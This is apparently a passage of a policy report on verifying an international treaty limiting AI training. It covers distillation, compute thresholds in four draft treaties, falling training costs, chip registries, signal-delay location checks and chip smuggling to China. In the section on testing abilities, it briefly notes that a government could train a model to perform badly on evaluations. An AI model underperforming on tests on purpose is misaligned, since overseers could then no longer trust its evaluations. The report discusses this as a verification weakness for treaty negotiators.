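Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight release, he finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it still led the open-weight models, so the lag had grown by the 29 days since its release, to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

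Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months for open-weight models between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The lag depends heavily on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the second figure may be more accurate. For hacking skills, which matter more to a treaty than most other skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6–7 months in October 2026.

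Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also give a rough idea of how far China is behind. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind. All the comparisons use released models, but American laboratories have stronger ones in-house, which outsiders cannot query and therefore cannot use for distillation. The real gap between the laboratories is probably larger than the comparisons suggest.

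### Caps for all and caps for some

If a treaty capped training for everyone, followers would lose the benefit of a teacher that keeps improving. The size of the loss depends on how much compute distillation saves. If it cuts the compute a follower needs to a third, the follower would have to triple its compute to make up for the missing teacher, which would take roughly eight months at the frontier's recent growth of about fivefold a year. The cap would thus slow followers even before their own training runs came near it.

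A cap below the level of existing models would work less well, because those models could still be used as teachers. If distillation cut the compute needed to a third, a developer could stay under a limit of 10^25 FLOP and build a model that would otherwise take 3 × 10^25. Negotiators could respond by lowering the limit or by adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total. The second rule would require inspectors to know where the training data came from, which is much harder to check than the number of chips.

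A one-sided cap would have worse effects. If it bound only the United States, Chinese companies could learn from the best American models and then continue with their own research. A model trained on another's answers sometimes overtakes it. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to distillation within the company. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out Chinese companies overtaking American ones in September 2026, saying, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. If the cap bound only China, its companies could still improve by learning from uncapped American models, possibly without any training run breaking the rules.

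### What a treaty could ask of providers

The obvious companies to apply controls are those that sell access to a model. The American agencies recommend that these companies verify customers' identities, watch for accounts whose use looks industrial, and share warning signs, such as query volumes and timing, with other model developers and cloud companies. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists further measures for suspected distillers, such as limiting the depth of reasoning they receive or giving them a weaker model without telling them. These measures could also disrupt the work of honest customers who are wrongly suspected, and the agencies want safety researchers and outside evaluators to be told about any such changes.

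The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has mechanisms for sharing information between developers, and the White House planned in April 2026 to share what it knows about distillation attempts, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. A treaty could make this voluntary cooperation mandatory and require providers to report large unexplained purchases to a common office.

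Inspectors could verify part of this. They could make test purchases under false names to see whether the identity checks work, and compare the tokens a provider has sold with the customers it has identified. They would need access to commercial records, though probably not to the content of conversations. They could not track the answers after the sale. Martindale notes that people also resell model outputs, which leaves the original provider with no suspicious customer to find. Lambert thinks blocking distillation completely is almost impossible and expects chip controls to achieve far more.

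A breach would be even harder to prove by examining the student model. Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude, which Lambert takes as a sign that their developers trained on Claude's outputs. But the models could also have learned to say this from web pages or from another company's open-weight model. In July 2026, Chinese officials told American officials that they were willing to act in cases of proven theft, according to Mediafax, but that offer will have little effect until both sides agree on what counts as proof.

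The two governments also disagree about whether there is anything to forbid. China's Commerce Ministry objects to the geographical restrictions in American companies' terms of use, so it would be unlikely to welcome a treaty that made them binding. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* thinks later rounds of the two countries' AI talks could take up distillation. The United States can require its own companies to check their customers without China's consent, and the companies have commercial reasons to want such checks anyway. Even perfect checks would protect only the abilities that closed models have and open-weight models lack. Closed models currently lead by about three to ten months, depending on the test. For all other abilities, a developer can download an open-weight model to use as the teacher and run it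 on its own chips, so no provider has a record of the questions.

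## Limits on training compute, and how fast they go out of date

A treaty can do little about copies of a finished model or about the answers that providers sell, so most drafts put their main limit on the training run. This limit is a compute threshold. The developer calculates the run's total FLOP in advance, and the agreement permits the run, requires a licence for it or forbids it, depending on that figure.

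Negotiators mainly want to limit what AI models can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute can stand in for ability because developers know in advance how much they will use, and because it has been a fairly good guide. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's error in predicting text falls steadily as its developer adds compute and data. Lower error usually goes with better results on practical tasks, according to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, though models occasionally show abilities that nobody forecast.

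A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about than a phrase such as "dangerous model". Arms control treaties have used numerical caps for the same reason. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

Lawmakers have already used compute thresholds, but to impose duties, whereas the treaty drafts would forbid runs above their highest thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

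### Four drafts

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical limits in four. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Draft | Forbids training above | Monitors or licenses training above | Limits on chip speed |
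|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitors clusters above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Forbids above 10^19 FLOP per second, licenses above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Forbids above 10^20 FLOP per second, licenses above 10^18 |

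A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.9 million in chip time, and one of 10^27 FLOP about $1.9 billion, assuming 40% utilisation and a price of $2.74 per chip-hour. The strictest draft would forbid runs that a small company could afford. The two most lenient drafts would have allowed even Grok 4's training run, though unpublished runs may have passed 10^27 FLOP since.

The limits on computing speed can matter more than the limits on total compute. If the speed limits refer to peak speed, Miotti and colleagues would allow a cluster of about 10,000 H100s, which would need almost eight years to reach their limit of 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre would allow about 100,000 H100s, which could reach 10^27 FLOP in 290 days. A speed limit also gives the other parties to a treaty more time to notice a forbidden training run before it ends.

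### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction if developers built it before learning how to control it. Their draft would stop progress towards it, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models. Governments that rate the danger lower would probably want higher limits on training compute, but they would need much the same ways to monitor and enforce them.

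The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every state to join, and would encourage this by letting members buy AI chips while normally refusing sales to non-members. Taiwan, where most of the chips are made, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

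Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, data and an estimate of the total compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Smaller runs would need no permission, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

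Scher and colleagues put the upper line slightly below the compute of strong models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This leaves some margin for better methods. They put the lower line where models had so far seemed harmless and where hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, including any further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them open-weight. A treaty cannot stop people from running these models, but it can forbid large modifications. Small modifications would escape the treaty. For example, the distillation run calculated earlier, at 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, is a thirteenth of the size at which monitoring begins.

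To enforce these limits, members would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. The register would list the location, number, type and connections of the chips, and members would update it every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but the owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

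Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Under optimistic assumptions, they would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The limit of sixteen was a compromise. Scher still put it at eight in an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Even a limit of eight might not stop an operator who links many small clusters, since *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calculates that such a network could exceed 10^24 FLOP.

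The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, spread training across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. It would not restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They include them because compute and better methods both drive progress, so better methods could continue to advance AI if the treaty limited only compute.

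### The same ability for less compute

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP because training a dangerous model takes that much compute. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so reaching the limit in that time would take about 2,900 chips. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability to a third every year, the requirement would fall to 1/81 in four years, and 36 chips could train an equally dangerous model in 100 days. About nine months later, 16 chips would be enough, and the MIRI draft would not require anyone to declare them.

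This decline is the main objection to compute thresholds, and its speed is very uncertain. The threefold rate, close to the halving every eight months mentioned earlier, comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models released up to 2023. Two later papers used different methods and reached similar figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and found a rate of about threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models' training compute with the length of the tasks they can complete and found 3.5-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

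The newest estimate is slightly lower, at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four earlier results to get this figure. The estimate relies mainly on the fall in compute needed to run models, so it is only an indirect guide to training.

Other studies find much faster progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked for the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. Among models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year by one averaging method and 60-fold by another. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed this research in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). He raised his best guess to tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and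 50-fold.

How long a limit lasts depends heavily on the rate chosen. The table applies four rates to the training run that takes 2,900 H100s today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | H100s after two years | H100s after four years | Time until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli) | 460 | 74 | 5.7 years |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 320 | 36 | 4.7 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 29 | Less than 1 | 2.3 years |
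| 60-fold (MIRI's highest) | Less than 1 | Less than 1 | 1.3 years |

Part of the disagreement arises because so much training compute is undisclosed that a trend may rest on a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. A trend based on that pair alone would imply that the training compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Developers also tune their models to well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

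The studies also measure different things. MIRI's figure measures progress in catching up with an ability that another model already has. This is the right measure for a treaty meant to keep a known danger out of reach, but part of the gain may come from distillation, which would help less once a treaty stopped the best models from improving. Distillation probably doesn't explain all of the gain, since Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

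*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) is more encouraging for supporters of a treaty. It attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the Transformer, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. In the paper's experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms could therefore be a by-product of growing compute. A cap on compute would then slow efficiency gains as well, and small hidden clusters would benefit less from those gains than the averages suggest.

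But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the results for frontier models are extrapolated from them by a factor of 100,000. Epoch AI also observes that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. A cap would probably slow the decline somewhat, but it would be rash to set a limit on the assumption that the cap would stop the decline.

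### Who gains from efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Both depend on hardware prices as well as training methods, and the combined change can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

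The chip time for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million at the rental price used above. If training methods become three times as efficient each year and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, roughly the past trend, training a model with the same ability would cost about $59,000 after four years. Someone who still spent $19 million would get a model that would have cost about $6 billion at the start.

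Without a treaty, the largest investors would therefore usually reach a dangerous ability first, and smaller developers would follow. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the time in between, for example by having the leading developers fix software vulnerabilities before others can train models that exploit them.

A fixed cap would disturb this order. Law-abiding developers would still get better models as methods improved, but they could no longer stay ahead by spending more. A state that secretly exceeded the cap tenfold might then have the best model, and the others would have no stronger one to defend themselves with. How much this matters depends on whether a stronger model helps the defender. It may in software security, but Pilz and colleagues think biotechnology could greatly favour the attacker. Where that is true, preventing the dangerous model matters more than having a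 better one.

### Gains that pre-training compute misses

A second objection is that developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. It also summarises a finding that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some tests. A threshold that counted only pre-training would miss these gains.

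The MIRI draft mostly avoids this problem because it counts every computation that changes a model's weights, including reinforcement learning. It does not count inference, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither does any existing law with a compute threshold. Ord estimates that using ten times as much inference compute to produce an answer improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. With 10,000 times the inference, a model trained on 10^24 FLOP could then perform almost like one trained on 10^27, which would in effect make the strictest of the four limits the most lenient.

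This estimate is an upper end rather than a typical case. Ord notes that many methods of using more inference stop improving results past a certain point, and that the gains are largest for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. But developers have been raising that point. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

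The need for chips gives some protection. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on large clusters, which a treaty would already monitor. That is plausible if the model serves millions of people, but not if it does a single task. In the earlier example of a stolen model, 16 H100s could complete about seven tasks a day, each using 10 million tokens of reasoning, or 10,000 times the length of a 1,000-token answer.

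### Keeping a limit current

The obvious response is to lower the limit as methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^22 after four years, and its cluster threshold would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three. Each reduction would cover more sites and more harmless research, and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues do not want anyone to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail well before that point. Lowering the limit would also be politically difficult. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold at once if delay posed a security risk, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree, and either might prefer the old limit if its own companies were doing well under it.

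Negotiators could also count more of the computation. A sound total would include reinforcement learning, the attempts the model generates for it, and all the training a model has ever had, so that developers could not evade the limit by splitting a large run into small ones. Developers would have to keep much fuller records, and inspectors would have to tell training from inference on the same chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of its pre-training compute, so an important change may barely raise even a complete count.

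Inference after release is harder to include, because it depends on what each user does with the model. Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Since the leading models now reason this way, the lower threshold would in practice apply to nearly all of them. Ord concedes that the rule would be more complicated, with fewer clear boundaries.

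Restricting research on efficiency would address the reason limits on training compute go out of date. Barnett thinks some restrictions are necessary if governments want to restrain AI for more than a few months. One precedent is the American law of 1946 that makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, but its application to private researchers has never been fully tested in court. The drawbacks would be serious, because the same improvements make harmless models cheaper, and officials would have to judge which work on data, software or chips was too general to permit.

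Compliance with the research ban would also be hard to check, because an efficiency experiment can be small and a researcher may never write a discovery down. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the forbidden research. Inspectors could interview them and watch for experts who disappear into secret programmes. But a state could refuse access to its classified laboratories, and researchers could move to countries outside the agreement. Scher called verification of the ban one of the weak points of the plan.

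AI systems that do research would weaken it further, since the people inspectors can interview would matter less. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought existing models could not obviously contribute much to building better ones, which was part of their case for leaving inference unrestricted. Tadepalli notes that by October 2026, AI companies were reporting that their models sped up research. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI improved itself at an accelerating pace in 49% of cases, even with a fixed stock of chips and no additional human researchers. The simulations leave out the compute needed for training and experiments, which a treaty would limit, so the 49% figure does not forecast what would happen under one. But they undermine the assumption that progress must be slow once the number of chips stops growing.

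The remaining option is to test a model's abilities directly. The EU can already classify a model as a systemic risk based on evaluations as well as compute. Tests would catch an unusually efficient model that a FLOP limit missed, and would spare a large but harmless one. But they require skilled testers and close access to the model, and Barnett warns that existing tests often fail to capture important abilities. A government that wanted to keep a model could also train it to do badly on the tests. Above all, testing a finished model comes too late, because by then there may be copies that nobody can find.

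Tests would be more useful during training. Inspectors could examine partly trained models from runs in the MIRI draft's monitored band and stop a run if the model's abilities grew faster than expected. The parties could also compare results from year to year to see how quickly models trained with the same amount of compute were becoming more capable, and so how far to lower the limit. This would work only for declared runs. If a secret programme found a more efficient training method, the parties would still be setting the limit based on older ones.

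## Tracking AI chips from factory to data centre

Inspectors can enforce a training limit only on chips they know about, so a treaty's parties would need a list of the world's AI chips and where they are. The easiest place to start the list is the supply chain, because only a few companies can make the chips.

### From lithography to the server

TSMC makes the processors for most new AI chips using ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, then mounts them together with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, with comparable scale or yield. The finished chips then go to server assemblers, distributors and data centres around the world, so the packaging plant is the last point at which inspectors could register nearly all new chips at a handful of sites.

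The memory makers' records would give inspectors a second way to count chips. Nvidia's B200, for example, uses eight HBM stacks, so a plant that received 8 million stacks should produce about a million B200s. If it reported only 900,000, inspectors would expect to find the other 800,000 stacks in its warehouse or among its rejects.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because it would need to be so large and complex. Simpler chips may be enough one day, but even then the factory making them would be easier to find than the data centre using them.

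China already makes some of its own chips. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, produces processors for Huawei on older deep-ultraviolet machines, and US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the processors it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone. China's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so its chip output should grow in 2027 and 2028 if the Chinese memory maker CXMT can make more of it. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least a few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

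Chip output that is small by world standards can still matter to a treaty. Huawei's Ascend 910C is roughly comparable to an H100, so 200,000 of them would be enough for two clusters, each the size of the one that trained the example model in 35 days. Inspectors would therefore need access to SMIC, CXMT and the Chinese packaging plants as well as to TSMC.

The United States is trying to slow Chinese chip production. The proposed MATCH Act would restrict sales of deep-ultraviolet lithography and advanced etching machines to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. The law would probably keep the supply chain narrow for some years, but it would also give China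 more reason to build its own machines. If China succeeded, a later treaty could no longer rely on a handful of foreign suppliers.

### A registry of chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would monitor both AI chips and the data centres that house them, but expect to rely more on the chips. They give several reasons. Developers are getting better at training one model across many data centres, so no single building need look suspicious. A secret data centre may also be hard to detect, while the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to watch. Finally, chips are closer to what a treaty would regulate, since a building matters only for the computing inside it.

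One way to track AI chips is to establish where each chip is at one moment and then keep it under watch. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations, but only three provide for inspections at chip factories.

| Stage | Entry in the registry | What inspectors compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging plant | Serial number and type of each finished chip | Processors and memory stacks delivered, rejects destroyed |
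| Server assembler | Which chips went into which server | Chips received and chips still in stock |
| Data centre | Owner, rack position and seal number | The assembler's shipping records and customs data |
| Repair, resale or scrapping | New owner and site, or proof of destruction | The chip itself or its remains |

Each time chips changed hands, the sender and receiver would both file a report. If a seller reported a shipment and no buyer confirmed it within a few days, inspectors would know which chips to ask about and who had them last.

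Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips and 1% of them are missing. If inspectors check 300 positions at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only 0.1% are missing, they need to check about 3,000 positions for the same chance. They could then put numbered seals on the racks and install cameras, and start the next visit by checking the seals. But technicians have to open servers to replace failed parts, and each time someone has to watch the work and fit a new seal.

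Inspections are also less effective when owners know the date, because they can move chips beforehand. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a bill before the US Congress allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. One-off checks are weaker still. A broker's order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) includes the order among its smuggling cases.

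The easiest way to hide a chip from the registry would be to report it as scrapped. If 3% of a stock of 20 million chips failed each year, owners would write off 600,000, and a false report of failure would look the same as a real one. The treaty would therefore have to require owners to hand in every dead chip, so that inspectors could check its identity and watch its destruction. If an owner resold a chip, one inspector would remove the seal at the old site and another would confirm the chip's arrival at the new one.

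Such a comparison revealed a gap at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unexplained. The gap does not prove that the chips went to China, since some may have been in storage or in transit. A registry with signed hand-overs would have revealed it much earlier.

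### Adding up the world's chips

Koopmanschap and Barten apply the same calculation to the whole world, using Epoch AI's data, which run to the end of 2025. Of 20.2 million chips made, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these, but that about a million chips would still have no known owner.

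An error of 1% in the total is about 200,000 chips, enough for two very large clusters. Errors of that size are easy to make. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April 2026 researchers found they had accidentally failed to subtract the cloud company Oracle's chips from the "other" category in a public dataset. This had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 H100s.

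Koopmanschap and Barten give their figures in chips, but the sizes of the total and of Epoch AI's correction suggest that the unit is H100-equivalents. Inspectors count physical chips, and one B200 has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. A registry would have to record both the number of chips and their H100-equivalents, because 80,000 missing B200s are as serious as 200,000 missing H100s.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that outside estimates cannot be much more exact because they rely largely on the sales that chip companies report. A company may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, weeks or months before the chips are in use. For the Google processors mentioned above, a one-month delay would leave about 270,000 chips between factory and data centre. The dataset records who owns the chips but not which country they are in.

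Treaty inspectors would have factory records, so they could count the world's AI chips much more accurately than researchers working from earnings reports. But the total is growing fast, with the computing power sold each quarter increasing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the world's stock would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and a 1% error would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough for five clusters of 100,000.

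### Location from signal delay

Visits are slow and expensive, and a chip can also report its position from a distance. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. Nothing travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The chip could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China, which is well over 1,500 km from Singapore at its nearest point. Timing the chip's replies to servers in several cities gives a circle around each server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

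An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so the chip can seem farther away than it is but never nearer. Replies from honest owners also arrive late, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours and equipment along the way adds delays. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the radius of the circle, so an honest owner with a slow connection may be unable to prove that a chip is where it should be. PC Guide reports that Nvidia's version is about as accurate as locating a computer by its internet address, which usually identifies the right country but not the building.

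Timing a chip's replies to a server is accurate enough to show that the chip has moved from Malaysia to China. It does little to detect a government moving chips from a declared site to a secret one 30 km away, because the reply time differs by only 0.2 milliseconds. Inspectors could put a timing server inside the declared building, but the time the chip takes to sign each reply would then have to vary very little.

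The check depends on the chip's key staying secret. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server, and that device would answer while the real chip ran somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security problem and think chips probably need better protection against tampering before a treaty could rely on them. Nvidia fuses the key into the silicon of its Blackwell chips at manufacture and never exposes it to software, which should stop ordinary smugglers. A state with its own chip laboratories could spend far more on extracting a key, and one successful method might work on every chip of the same design.

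### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already offers a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, the owner installs a small program on each server to collect data on the chips' condition. Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips can also sign evidence that they are genuine and unaltered, and an Nvidia service checks the signatures daily or on demand. The older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, can report their condition but cannot be checked this way. The software estimates location from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

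The tool was voluntary until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool covers over 100,000 chips so far, at most around 1% of the world's stock. It cannot switch a chip off, according to TechSpot, and Nvidia has not said what will happen to a customer who refuses to run it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. If a smuggled chip's new owner does not install the tool, the chip stops reporting. The missing reports are useful only if someone keeps a list of the chips that should be reporting and visits the chip's last known address.

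The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way to detect whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country. The department could choose signal-based location, but it could instead accept inspections or statements from the companies.

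The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, but Nvidia decided a few weeks later to require its own software, which makes Foster's account easy to believe.

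On 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. None of the three bills is law yet, but Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

### Smuggling to China

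The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and its experience is the best available test of chip tracking. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's computing capacity and a third of China's.

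Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. The first estimate, about 530,000, starts from indictments and press investigations of chips that left legal channels, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second, about 700,000, multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one probably sells. The two estimates' ranges overlap widely, which is reassuring, but both depend on guesses about activity nobody has observed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

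The publicly alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them, Megaspeed and Supermicro, account for almost 90% of that. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, containing roughly 80,000 chips, to a front company that sent them on to China. In the indictment, they explicitly allege that servers worth $510 million arrived there, all in April and May 2025. Most of these allegations are unproven, but a plea deal in the much smaller Hao Global case covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. In November 2025, prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals with smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

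Customs records offer independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often differ, but a sixfold gap is hard to explain by accounting differences alone. A registry could make this comparison every month, using serial numbers instead of dollar values.

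Informants may also help. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that could give people who report smuggling 10–30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed the House's approval.

Even with smuggling on this scale, China had far fewer AI chips than the United States, so the controls have had some effect. But a treaty that limits training has to stop a violator from assembling even one forbidden cluster, which is much harder than keeping a rival behind. The lower end of Epoch AI's range would fill almost three clusters of 100,000 H100s, and the upper end would fill 13 more.

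### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on them in another country. A registry of locations would not detect this, because the chips stay where their owners say they are. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are commercially available to rent.

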